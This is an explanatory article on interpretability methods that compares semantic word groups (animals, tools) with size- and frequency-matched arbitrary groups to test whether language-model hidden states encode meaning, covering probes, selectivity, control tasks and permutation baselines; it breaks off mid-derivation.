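# Semantic groups against matched arbitrary groups: testing whether a model's hidden states encode meaning

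## What is tested when hidden states are said to encode meaning?

Comparing semantic groups with matched arbitrary groups tests claims about what a language model represents in its hidden states, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A researcher measures how similar the hidden states are for members of a meaningful category, such as animals, then repeats the measurement on random groups of the same size. If the random groups score as well as the animals, the first measurement gave no information about meaning. The method belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside neural networks. Many of the method's word lists come from the psychology of categories, and its tests come from ordinary statistics.

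### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it looks up a vector, a fixed list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises that vector step by step. In the transformer, the dominant design for language models, every layer adds two things to it. An attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward step transforms the vector at its own position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the process as a running sum, leaving out some rescaling:

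h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the token's hidden state at layer ℓ. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a short word in a sentence yields 32 different vectors, one per layer.

A model looks up the same vector for "saw" in "she saw the bridge" and "she sharpened the saw". The hidden states in later layers differ because attention has mixed in the neighbouring words. Even before that mixing, the input vectors group partly by meaning. Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted the 50,265 input vectors of RoBERTa, an older model, into 200 clusters and read through them by hand. One cluster centred on "animals", "birds", "cats" and "dogs", and another on "blade", "knife", "rope" and "handle". But other clusters followed capital letters or a shared ending such as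 "-ing", so vectors can also group together for reasons other than meaning.

Researchers also have to decide how to get a single hidden state for each word. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) studied 5,000 common nouns in eight models. In one condition they put each noun into a short question about its meaning, and in another they averaged its hidden states over 50 natural sentences. Where a model split a noun into several tokens, they averaged over the pieces. They then compared the similarities between hidden states with the model's own choices of related words. The match was closest about 30% of the way up the network for the short prompts, but about 72% of the way up for the averaged sentences. Findings about a model's hidden states therefore depend on the layers tested and how the vectors were extracted.

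### Exemplars and categories

An exemplar is one member of a category, as "horse" is of animals. The categories come from outside the model, usually from a dictionary-like database or from people's judgements. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s. Participants in those experiments had also rated how typical each item was of its category. For example, a robin is a very typical bird, but a bat, which some people still class as a bird, is not. The researchers clustered the models' vectors and compared the clusters with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Agreement at each model's best layer averaged about 0.55. The match with typicality was poor, with correlations below 0.2 for most models. Tests that divide words into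 groups measure whether a model separates categories where people do, and a model can roughly do this without reproducing much of how typical people find each member.

Most of what follows concerns a category pair, which is two categories compared with each other. The running example has four animals (horse, dog, cow, sheep) and four tools (hammer, saw, drill, chisel).

### Measuring whether a group holds together

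The most common test uses a linear probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states while the model stays fixed. For two categories, such as animals and tools, the probe multiplies each number in a word's hidden state by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and labels the word an animal if the total is positive and a tool otherwise. Its score is the share of words it labels correctly. This score is hard to interpret alone because it depends on the classifier and the word list as well as the model. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low, and compared with what. Selectivity provides one comparison by subtracting the probe's accuracy on random labels from its accuracy on the real ones.

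A prediction test needs no trained classifier. It predicts each word's hidden state as the centroid, or average, of the hidden states of the other words in its group, then measures the error. In a simplified example where each hidden state is a single number, the invented values are horse 6, dog 5, cow 7, sheep 6, hammer 2, saw 1, drill 3 and chisel 2. When "dog" is grouped with the other three animals, the prediction is (6 + 7 + 6) / 3 = 6.33, an error of 1.33. When it is grouped with "horse", "hammer" and "saw", the prediction is (6 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 3, and the error grows to 2. The test repeats this for all eight words and averages the squared errors.

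Leaving the word out of the centroid is essential. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Four unit-length vectors at right angles to one another therefore have no similarity, yet each has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the centroid of all four, because it makes up a quarter of that centroid. With the word left out, the figure falls to 0. *Instantiation* (Gupta, Boleda and Padó, 2018) encountered this problem with an older kind of word vector, which gives each name one fixed vector. Names such as "Madame Curie" had an average similarity of 0.55 to the centroid of their category, and the paper warns that a high value is unsurprising given how a centroid is defined.

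Their more informative figures come from comparing pairs of words directly. Names within a category had an average similarity of 0.22, against 0.05 across categories. The usual similarity measure is the mean similarity within groups minus the mean similarity between them. In the eight-word example, any division into fours gives 12 pairs within groups and 16 between. The subtraction matters because similarity between groups can also be high. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports similarities for an image classifier of 0.85 among animal classes, 0.86 among vehicle classes and 0.72 between animals and vehicles. The animal classes are therefore only about 0.13 more similar to each other than to the vehicle classes, which the 0.85 alone would not show. Language models have the same problem because their hidden states tend to lie in a narrow cone, where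 almost any two vectors are similar. Schiekiera and colleagues subtracted the average vector of the whole vocabulary before computing similarities.

These measurements overlap more than you would expect from their names. For vectors of length one, the dot product of a word with the centroid of its fellow members equals its average cosine similarity to them. When a paper reports both a prediction test and a within-group similarity, the two often measure nearly the same thing, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

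### Readout, carry-over and use

"The hidden states encode meaning" can stand for three claims, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim, readout, is that someone with access to the hidden states can recover the category of the words examined. A good probe score on those words supports this claim if the score holds up against a sensible comparison, but it does not show that the model uses the category. *What do your logits know?* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating probes as a measure of which information is available, not which information has a causal role.

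Carry-over is a stricter test. A probe or centroid built from "horse", "dog" and "cow" should also place "sheep", which was not used to build it, on the animal side. No form of the test word can appear in the training data. Many vocabularies hold "dog" and "Dog" as separate tokens, and if one is in the training data and the other in the test data, the probe may succeed only because the two are near-copies.

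A network can score well on a test because the test reuses words from its training data. Gupta and colleagues trained a network on their word vectors to decide whether a name belonged to a category, with plausible wrong answers mixed in, such as George Washington paired with "astronomer". When names and category words from the training data could reappear in the test, the network scored 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the researchers removed every such overlap, it scored 0.69. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 0.67, so nearly all of the network's advantage over that baseline came from the reused words.

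New words from the same source are also a fairly mild test. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) studies probes that estimate a language learner's proficiency from a model's hidden states as it processes the learner's essay. Each collection of essays had its own languages, writing prompts and mix of proficiency levels, so a probe could do well on held-out essays by identifying which collection they came from. The probes failed to generalize to other collections. Formal measures of abstraction build on this idea of generalizing to changed conditions.

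The strongest claim is that the model uses the category when it produces its output. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a criterion of this kind from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, under which a pattern of activity represents something only if the system uses the information to perform its task. In practice, a probe can read out information that the model does not yet use. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied saved copies of the model Pythia from different stages of its training. After "The keys to the cabinet", an early copy gave "is" a higher score than "are". Yet probes on the hidden states of such early copies could already tell singular subjects from plural ones, before the model's output layer had learned to express that information.

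Researchers test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by intervening on the hidden state. In amnesic probing, they remove the component along the probe's direction, run the rest of the model, and check whether its output changes. If it does, the removed component mattered for that behaviour. If the output stays the same, the result is ambiguous, because the model may encode the same information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out.

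Researchers can also add a direction instead of removing one. In *Signatures of semantic search in the activations of large language models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) asked five models to name as many animals as they could. Partway through the list, they added a vector for a different category of animal, such as pets or water animals, and recorded whether the next animal came from that category. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, it did in up to 68% of trials. That result came at layer 40 of 42, using vectors built from the output weights of the category's own words, traced back to that layer. Raising the scores of certain words just before the output will naturally make the model produce them. A vector built from a category label such as "water" is better evidence, because the label is not itself an animal, and it reached 45% at layer 32. The experiment shows that such a direction can redirect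 the list, but not that the model normally relies on it.

Comparing semantic groups with arbitrary ones mainly tests readout and carry-over. It can show that the division into animals and tools is easier to read from the hidden states than other divisions and, with held-out exemplars, that this advantage extends to new members. Because the comparison changes only the words' labels and not the model's computation, it cannot show that any later layer depends on the division.

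### Eight words, 35 splits

Four animal words and four tool words can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight words, but this counts each split twice, once for each half. One split is semantic, with the animals in one group and the tools in the other. Another 16 swap one animal for one tool (four choices of animal times four of tool), and the remaining 18 put two animals and two tools in each group. Swapping three words gives the same splits as swapping one.

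With the invented one-number hidden states from above, the prediction test gives these errors, where lower is better:

| Split | Number of splits | One half, for example | Mean squared error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals against tools | 1 | horse, dog, cow, sheep | 0.89 | – |
| One word exchanged | 16 | horse, dog, cow, chisel | 6.11 | 4.00 to 7.56 |
| Two animals and two tools in each half | 18 | horse, dog, hammer, saw | 7.85 | 7.56 to 8.00 |

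The 34 other splits have an average error of 7.03. If the score is the negative of the error, so that higher is better, the semantic advantage (the semantic split's score minus the mean score of the others) is 6.14. The 16 splits in the middle row are arbitrary in the sense that nobody would propose them as categories, but each half still holds three words of one kind, and most of them score better than the evenly mixed splits for that reason. The average over all 34 therefore includes splits that partly follow meaning, which makes the semantic advantage smaller than it would be against evenly mixed splits alone.

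The numbers in this example were chosen so that the animal grouping would score highest. Real hidden states have thousands of coordinates, which may reflect how common a word is, how long it is or whether it can also be used as a verb, as well as its meaning. As in the table, the test is whether the one semantic split scores better than the other 34, and by how much.

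## Why is it not enough for a probe to beat chance?

With only a few words and thousands of coordinates, a probe can often separate arbitrary groups as well as it separates animals from tools. Guessing gets half the words right when the two groups are equal in size, but a score of 90% or 100% on animals and tools is evidence that the hidden states encode that distinction only if the same probe scores lower on arbitrary groups.

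### A linear probe can fit any split of a few words

In symbols, a linear probe labels a word by the sign of w · x + b, with x for the hidden state, w for the weights and b for the constant. Write y = +1 for the words in one group and y = −1 for the words in the other. The probe fits the split perfectly if it satisfies one equation for each word i:

w · xᵢ + b = yᵢ

That makes n equations for n words, with d + 1 unknowns (one weight for each of the d coordinates, plus the constant). If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, the equations have a solution for every choice of labels. General position means that no two points coincide, no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on in higher dimensions. The hidden states of different words practically always satisfy this.

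In the running example, each hidden state is a single number, so one cut-off can produce only one of the 35 splits, animals against tools. With seven coordinates, a linear probe can produce all 35. With the 4,096 coordinates of Llama-3.1-8B, it can fit any labelling of up to 4,097 words. With twice as many words, 8,194, it can still fit exactly half of all possible labellings.

A perfect score on the words used for fitting is therefore no evidence about whether the hidden states encode meaning, so researchers test their probes on data they have set aside. Whether that solves the problem depends on how those data differ from the data used for fitting.

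### Control tasks and selectivity

The standard remedy comes from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019). They trained probes on about 40,000 sentences to read a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. There were 45 possible tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb, and the probes reached roughly 97% accuracy on other sentences. Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of this accuracy a probe could achieve by learning a tag for each word separately.

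For every word type, meaning a distinct word however often it occurs, they drew one tag at random. Common tags came up more often in the draw, so the overall mix of tags stayed about the same. Every occurrence of the word then carried its random tag, whatever the sentence. "Dog" might be a preposition throughout the corpus. A probe can do well on this control task only by recognising each word and recalling its tag. Selectivity, the real score minus this control score, differs widely between probes with almost the same accuracy:

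| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural probe gets almost 93% of the meaningless tags right, so its 97.3% accuracy is little evidence of how ELMo organises parts of speech. A researcher comparing accuracy alone would still choose it, because it is 0.1 points better. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, did not reliably raise selectivity, although it was then the most popular way to constrain probes.

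When selectivity is low, the probe's score could come from a well-organised property or from a memorised list, so the property may still be present. Selectivity can even be negative. Hewitt and Liang's neural probe scored 92.3 at finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, and 93.0 on the control task. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) also reports negative selectivity at every stage of training examined, in two sizes of the Pythia model, for two grammatical properties: a word's distance from the word it depends on, and its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree. Both properties vary with the sentence, whereas a control label depends only on the word, so the control task was easier.

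### Repeated words and new words

Hewitt and Liang tested on new sentences, but most of the words in those sentences had already appeared in training. They point out that the highest possible score on the control is therefore the share of test words that also occur in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, add that a look-up table reaches this score without learning any weights. It stores the tag of every training word and gives unknown words the most common tag. If 5% of the test words were new and the most common tag covered 15% of words, the table would score 1 − 0.05 × 0.85, or about 96%.

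The same thing can happen with animals and tools. Suppose a researcher collects 50 sentences for each of the eight words, trains a probe on 40 per word and tests it on the other 10. All 80 test hidden states are new to the probe, but they come from the same eight words it was trained on. A probe that can recognise "horse" will label it correctly under any split, so accuracy could be close to 100% on all 35 splits.

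Now suppose the researcher sets aside every sentence containing "sheep". Under the animal split, a probe trained on the other seven words can succeed if "sheep" lies near "horse", "dog" and "cow". If the labels are assigned at random, the other seven labels help predict the eighth only through the sizes of the groups. If each label is drawn independently, no probe, however flexible, can beat chance on new words on average over many draws. A probe can still beat chance on a single draw, either by luck or because the draw happens to put most of the animals together.

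Wang and colleagues used both arrangements in one study. In their seven classification tasks, training and test data shared words, so a control probe could score well by memorising. In the other five tasks, the probe predicted a number, such as how common a token is or how likely one token is to follow another. They put 80% of the tokens, pairs or triples in the training set and the rest in the test set, with no overlap. The control probe had to predict a random number assigned to each item. They scored predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The control's R² stayed below zero throughout training in both models, while the real probe for token frequency reached about 0.89.

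For pairs, Wang and colleagues tested only on new pairs whose two tokens had each appeared in training. Memorising training pairs could not help, because each random number was assigned to a whole pair, but the real probe could still apply what it had learned about the tokens. Subtracting a negative control score makes selectivity larger than the real probe's score, so readers need to see both figures.

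*Knowing Before Answering* (Huq, Child and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that reads from a model's hidden state whether the documents in a prompt are sufficient to answer a question, insufficient or contradictory. Each of 2,391 questions appeared in three versions, one per label, and all versions of a question went to the same side of the train-test split. The probe's accuracy with the real labels ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 across 16 models. In a control on 13 of those models, accuracy with shuffled labels averaged 0.332, almost exactly the one third expected by chance.

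If a researcher shuffles each item's label separately, the score will land near one third even when questions repeat, because two versions of the same question no longer share a label. The same applies to *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), whose control shuffles the training labels but not the test labels. These shuffles check that the procedure has no built-in bias, but they can't detect memorising the way Hewitt and Liang's control does, because a memorised label doesn't help on the test.

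### What the control adds when the words are new

A control with arbitrary labels can be useful even when every test word is new. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) omits it on the grounds that a probe for arbitrary labels must fall to chance on new words. Its probes read from hidden states how many times a letter occurs in a word, and no word appears in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The paper is right that memorised words can't help in such a test, but closely related words can still end up in different sets. For example, "apple" could be in training and "apples" in the test, and the two have nearly the same letters and probably similar hidden states.

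A control reveals such a leak only if it gives near-copies the same random label. If "dog" and "Dog" receive separate random labels, the control stays at chance even though the real probe still benefits from the near-copies. When every form of a word shares one random label, a control score above chance shows that the forms have leaked across the split. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this idea to position. It uses probes to tell successful from failed cases from hidden states taken at different points in a model's written reasoning, and a probe might succeed by detecting only how far along the state is. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that position still predicts the success rate but nothing else about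 the state does. All 50 of the main probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama-3.1-8B on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Random labels don't control for surface differences between the real groups, such as word length. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore adds a second control, the best classifier that can be built from those differences alone.

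The control also gives the right baseline when accuracy on arbitrary groups differs from that of random guessing. Suppose a classifier uses the same one-number hidden states and assigns each word to the group with the nearer centroid, leaving that word out of its own group's centroid. Random guessing would get 50% right. The classifier gets all eight words right on the animal and tool split, but it averages only 14% on the 18 evenly mixed splits and gets every word wrong on ten of them.

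One of those ten puts horse (6), sheep (6), hammer (2) and chisel (2) against dog (5), cow (7), saw (1) and drill (3). Both groups average 4. Leaving out "horse" lowers its own group's centroid to 3.33, so "horse" is closer to the other group. The same thing happens to every other word when it is left out. The average over all 34 arbitrary splits is 43%, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. A researcher who used 50% as the baseline would therefore underrate any real grouping in this test.

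The effect shrinks as the groups grow. *To See or To Please* (2026) describes a random-label control on 1,000 hidden states from each of three models that process both images and text. Average accuracy was between 0.478 and 0.486, slightly under one half, possibly for the same reason. The same probe reached at least 0.99 when telling real pictures from noise images. In other tasks the baseline is higher than blind guessing would give. *Refit the Probe* (2026) includes a task built on the six ways of ordering three objects, where blind guessing would give 0.167. Some answers are more common at certain positions, which raises the baseline to 0.177, and the shuffled-label controls averaged between 0.175 and 0.179.

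Cosine similarity has no fixed chance level. Suppose every hidden state is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and a word-specific vector of length 1 at right angles to it. If the word-specific vectors of two unrelated words are also at right angles to each other, the hidden states have a cosine similarity of 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.90. If the word-specific vectors of two animal words, or of two tool words, have a cosine similarity of 0.3, the hidden states have a similarity of (9 + 0.3) / 10 = 0.93.

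Animals can have an average similarity of 0.93 without forming a tight cluster, because an animal and a tool can be almost as similar. If pairs of the same kind average 0.93 and mixed pairs average 0.90, a group of two animals and two tools averages (2 × 0.93 + 4 × 0.90) / 6 = 0.91, so the semantic advantage is 0.02. If the researcher subtracts the shared vector first, the animals average 0.3 and the mixed group 0.1, for an advantage of 0.2. The animals score higher in both cases, but the advantage is ten times larger after the subtraction. Raw cosine advantages from two layers are therefore hard to compare if one layer has a larger shared component.

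Linear probes are much less sensitive to this. Subtracting a vector m from every hidden state changes w · x + b to w · x + (b − w · m). Only the constant changes, so the probe can draw exactly the same boundaries. The subtraction can still affect training. Wang and colleagues centred their data, then checked that their main findings held without centring.

### Does the control score belong to the probe alone?

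Hewitt and Liang reasoned that random labels have nothing to do with the model, so any accuracy on the control must come from the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) report a result that contradicts this. They placed learned vectors in front of the input and had GPT-2, with its own weights unchanged, produce the part-of-speech tag as its next token, rather than training a separate classifier. They compared this method with two ordinary probes, first on the trained GPT-2 and then on a copy with randomly reset weights.

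| Method | Trained model, real tags (%) | Trained model, random tags (%) | Reset model, real tags (%) | Reset model, random tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Neural probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.80 points against 24.43 and 40.81. But it is the best of the three when they are compared on the reset model, which has learned nothing about language. Prompting scores 13.14 on the real tags there, barely more than the 12.58 from always giving the most common tag, whereas the ordinary probes learn a good deal of the task by themselves. The last column shows why the two rankings differ. Every method did worse on random tags after the model's weights were reset, which should not happen if control accuracy depends only on the probe.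 Training a language model evidently makes its words easier to tell apart, which raises the control score.

Prompting is an awkward test case because the added vectors change the computation inside GPT-2. But the ordinary probes don't change the hidden states, and they dropped too, by 24 and 13 points. Earlier figures show a similar pattern. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained the same kind of neural probe on three layers of ELMo, and its control accuracy fell from 96.3% at the input layer to 91.9% at the next and 89.4% at the last. Hewitt and Liang had reported that a linear probe was less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Control accuracy therefore fell from 71.2 to 65.2, which accounts for the entire gain in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggested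 that word identity might be easier to read from the first layer.

A related dispute had begun two years before Li and colleagues' paper, when Pimentel and colleagues rejected the choice between "the hidden states encode it" and "the probe learned it". They said probing should estimate mutual information, which is how much knowing the hidden state reduces uncertainty about the label. A better probe gives a closer estimate, so they recommended the most accurate one available and saw no reason to penalise memorising, which is part of knowing a language. But processing can't add information, and none is lost if no two inputs produce exactly the same hidden states. Those states would then contain exactly as much information about the labels as the original sentence does, so a perfect probe would reveal something about language but nothing about the model. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that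 the field should study how easily information can be extracted, but left open how to measure this.

Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original distinction by splitting a probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, into three parts:

error = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

H(T) is the uncertainty in the labels T, I(T; R) is the mutual information between the labels and the hidden states R, and KL measures how far the probe's predictions are from the best possible ones. Since H(T) is fixed, a low error can reflect informative hidden states or a probe that has learned the task well. They also derived that selectivity, when measured with cross-entropy, has nearly the same error as Pimentel and colleagues' alternative, which keeps the labels and replaces the hidden states with less informative vectors. The experimental support is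 weak, with a rank correlation between the two criteria of only 0.09 to 0.16 across more than 10,000 probe settings per language.

Their derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the hidden states. This is false when words repeat, because a probe can predict the fixed random tag for "dog" from any hidden state that identifies the word as "dog". Li and colleagues observed this dependence. The assumption holds for held-out words, because the hidden state of an unseen word carries no information about its randomly assigned label.

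Voita and Titov proposed measuring how easily a probe can extract labels by counting the bits needed to send those labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The count includes both the probe and the corrections for its errors. A simple rule takes fewer bits to send than a long list of exceptions. On ELMo's first layer above the input, a neural probe scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones, but the real tags took 85 kilobits and the random tags 470. At the input layer, the random tags had the higher accuracy, 96.3% against 93.7%, but still took more bits, 267 kilobits against 163.

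Researchers still often read the control score in the original way. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) attributes any above-chance accuracy on random labels to the probe's capacity. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, treat selectivity as the part of a score that comes from the model's knowledge. They found positive selectivity at every layer for all six languages except Igbo. If Li and colleagues are right, the models may still encode Igbo parts of speech, because hidden states that identify Igbo words well would also raise the control score.

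The objection matters most when someone compares selectivity between layers or models, because words may be easier to identify in one than in the other. Comparing semantic and arbitrary groups within one layer uses the same words, hidden states and kind of probe for both. If the probe also wasn't trained on the test words, being able to identify them doesn't help it guess their arbitrary labels.

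## What must the arbitrary groups be matched on, and how are they built?

An arbitrary grouping is a fair comparison for the division into animals and tools only if meaning is the sole difference between them. The number of words in each group matters most directly, because the prediction test favours large groups even when the hidden states have no structure.

### Group size

The prediction test estimates a word's hidden state from the centroid of the other n − 1 words in its group. Suppose the words in a group scatter independently around a common mean, with variance σ². The word itself then lies an average squared distance of σ² from that mean. The centroid lies closer, at σ² / (n − 1), because averaging n − 1 independent values divides their variance by n − 1. The two deviations are independent, so their squares add:

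expected squared error = σ² × (1 + 1/(n − 1))

For hidden states, σ² is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates.

If the groups mean nothing, each has the same expected variance as the whole word list, which we can set to 1. Groups of 10 then have an expected error of 1 + 1/9 = 1.11, and groups of 3 have 1 + 1/2 = 1.50. A researcher who compared ten animals with random groups of three could therefore find a 26% lower error for the animals from group size alone.

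For a fixed word list, the formula also gives the exact average error over all random groups, if the variance is computed by dividing by the number of words minus one. The eight invented hidden states from the running example have a variance of 36/7 ≈ 5.14, so the formula gives 36/7 × 4/3 ≈ 6.86, which matches the average error over all 35 splits, including the real one.

Cosine similarity to the centroid also depends on group size. If every two words in a group have a similarity of 0.2, each word has a similarity of 0.26 to the centroid of the others in a group of 3, but 0.37 in a group of 10. The average similarity between pairs of words has the same expected value at every group size, although it varies more between small groups. The simplest precaution is to match each semantic group with an arbitrary group of the same size, so that ten animals and six tools are compared with arbitrary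 groups of ten and six, not two groups of eight.

### When an advantage is real but useless

Matching group sizes makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't make the centroid a good predictor. Suppose 50 words fall into ten categories of five, and the variance within categories is 5% below the total. With the total variance set to 1, the category centroids give an error of 0.95 × 1.25 = 1.19, against 1.25 for arbitrary groups of five. With enough data, a researcher could show that the categories' lower error is not due to chance.

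Predicting each word from the mean of the other 49 words, ignoring the categories, gives an error of 1 + 1/49 = 1.02, which is lower than either. A 5% reduction in variance is too small to offset the noise in a centroid of four words. To match the overall mean's error, the variance within categories would have to fall to 1.02 / 1.25 = 0.82, a reduction of 18%. With 200 words in groups of 20, a reduction of about 4.5% would be enough.

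The categories in this example do carry some information. A prediction that moved a sixth of the way from the overall mean to the category centroid would have an error of about 1.01. But if a paper reports only 1.19 against 1.25, readers can't tell that the centroids predict worse than no categories at all, so the paper should also report the error of the overall mean.

### Frequency, length and vector norm

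Words can also lie close together because they are about equally common. In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) tracked the input vectors of two models, Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B, through training. They found that distances between vectors increasingly reflected differences in frequency rank, long after most of the semantic and grammatical structure had stabilized. If the animals on a list are all everyday words, some of their similarity may come from their similar frequency.

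The same study suggests matching on frequency rank rather than raw counts. The most common and third most common words are two ranks apart but differ by 2.3 billion occurrences in the text the researchers counted. During training, how closely the vectors matched raw counts rose and then fell, while how closely they matched rank rose steadily.

Frequency is also related to a vector's norm, or length. *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance* (2024) summarises three earlier studies of BERT, an older language model. Two found that the norm of a word's hidden states correlates with its frequency, and the third found that the hidden states of common words tend to spread over a larger region. Norm affects the prediction test because halving every vector in a group cuts its squared error to a quarter, so a category with short vectors looks tightly clustered even if its members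 point in quite different directions.

Matching on norm is more debatable than matching on frequency. If a model gives animal words shorter vectors because of something it has learned about animals, matching on norm removes part of the effect under study. I would want to see the result with and without this match. Cosine similarity avoids the question because it ignores norm.

Psychologists designing word experiments have long matched their lists on length and spelling as well. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) uses 40 German nouns chosen mainly to vary in concreteness. The researchers kept word length between 5 and 9 letters and matched the nouns on frequency and on OLD20, the average number of letter changes needed to turn a word into each of its 20 closest neighbours. They added eight common and eight rare nouns with similar concreteness, length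 and spelling. A split like that is useful for hidden states too, because if separating common from rare nouns scores nearly as well as separating animals from tools, the frequency match needs to be strict.

Each member of a semantic group needs its own match in the arbitrary group, because matching the groups' averages is not enough. Ten words near frequency rank 5,000 have the same average rank as five words near 100 and five near 9,900. If a model places words of similar rank together, the second group would probably be more scattered, and the first would appear more tightly clustered for reasons unrelated to meaning.

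### Four ways to build the groups

The four usual ways to build the arbitrary groups keep different things fixed, so they test different null hypotheses. A null hypothesis here is the claim that would have to be false for the semantic groups to outperform the arbitrary ones by more than chance.

| Construction | What it keeps fixed | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all labels | The words and the group sizes | The category labels have nothing to do with the hidden states |
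| Redraw from a matched vocabulary | Group size, and each member's frequency, length and norm | The category holds together no better than other words with the same surface properties |
| Shuffle within strata | The words, and the number from each category in each stratum | Among words in the same stratum, the labels have nothing to do with the hidden states |
| Cross the categories | The words, with equal numbers from each category in every group | The real division is no easier to read than divisions that cut across it |

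**Shuffling all labels** takes the least work. You randomly shuffle the labels among the words, then score the new groups exactly as you scored the real ones. You repeat this many times, or list every split if there are as few as 35. Any real difference between the categories, including a difference in word frequency, can lead you to reject this null hypothesis.

Papadimitriou and Prince used looser matching when they tested whether input vectors reflect the verb classes of VerbNet, a database that groups verbs by the sentence patterns they allow. Their baseline had the same number of classes and the same number of words per class, but they filled it with randomly sampled tokens, so it matched only size. Shuffling the class labels among the VerbNet verbs would also have kept the words the same. The researchers say their approach can't separate frequency from some of the other factors they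 tested.

**Redrawing from a matched vocabulary** replaces the category with other words:

1. Choose a pool of candidate words, and remove the category's members and all their other forms.
2. Sort the pool into bins by frequency rank, length and norm.
3. For each member of the category, draw one word from the same bin, without using any word twice.
4. If a bin is empty, take the nearest bin that isn't, and record how often this happens.
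5. Score the new group in the same way as the category, and repeat with fresh draws.

The pool from which the arbitrary groups are drawn matters as much as the bins. If it contains verbs, names and fragments of words, the animals may cluster more tightly merely because they are all nouns. A pool of concrete nouns makes the comparison stricter. Even then, the test shows only that animals cluster more tightly than mixed nouns do. Animals and tools could both pass it while overlapping with each other, so a claim about the difference between them also requires a test that shuffles words between those two categories.

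**Shuffling within strata** controls for a confound such as word frequency without replacing any words. The experimenter divides the words into strata, for example common and rare, and shuffles the labels separately within each one. If three of the four common words are animals, every shuffle also labels three of the four as animals.

In the running example, suppose "horse", "dog", "cow" and "hammer" are common and the other four words are rare. With four choices for the common word labelled as a tool and four for the rare word labelled as an animal, there are 16 splits, including the real one, instead of 35. The other 15 have an average error of 7.17, so the semantic advantage is 6.28, compared with 6.14 against all 34 arbitrary splits. The advantage hardly changes because the numbers were invented without taking frequency into account.

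Matching can make a large difference in real data. *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues, 2018) studied classifiers that detect Parkinson's disease from phone recordings of people walking. Most of the patients were older than the people without the disease, and age also affects walking. The classifiers scored above 0.81, where guessing gives 0.5. When the researchers shuffled the diagnoses within groups of the same sex and age band, the classifiers still scored about 0.7. Much of the original score therefore came from age and sex, and the researchers estimated the performance without them at about 0.66.

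They also compared age bands of different widths. The shuffled labels gave a much lower score with two bands than with four, because age still differed between patients and others inside each band. Two frequency strata could fail in the same way if the animals in the common stratum were still more common than the tools. Matching people one to one removed the effect of age and sex but left fewer people to test, so the shuffled scores varied more.

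The average over these shuffles is not a clean measure of what the confound contributes. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) proves this for the covariance between a feature X and a label Y, when both depend on a confounder A. Write θ for the strength of each link, with every variable scaled to a variance of 1. The real covariance is θ(XY) + θ(XA)θ(AY), and the shuffled covariance averages θ(XA)θ(AY) + θ(XY)θ(AY)². Subtracting one from the other leaves

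θ(XY) × (1 − θ(AY)²)

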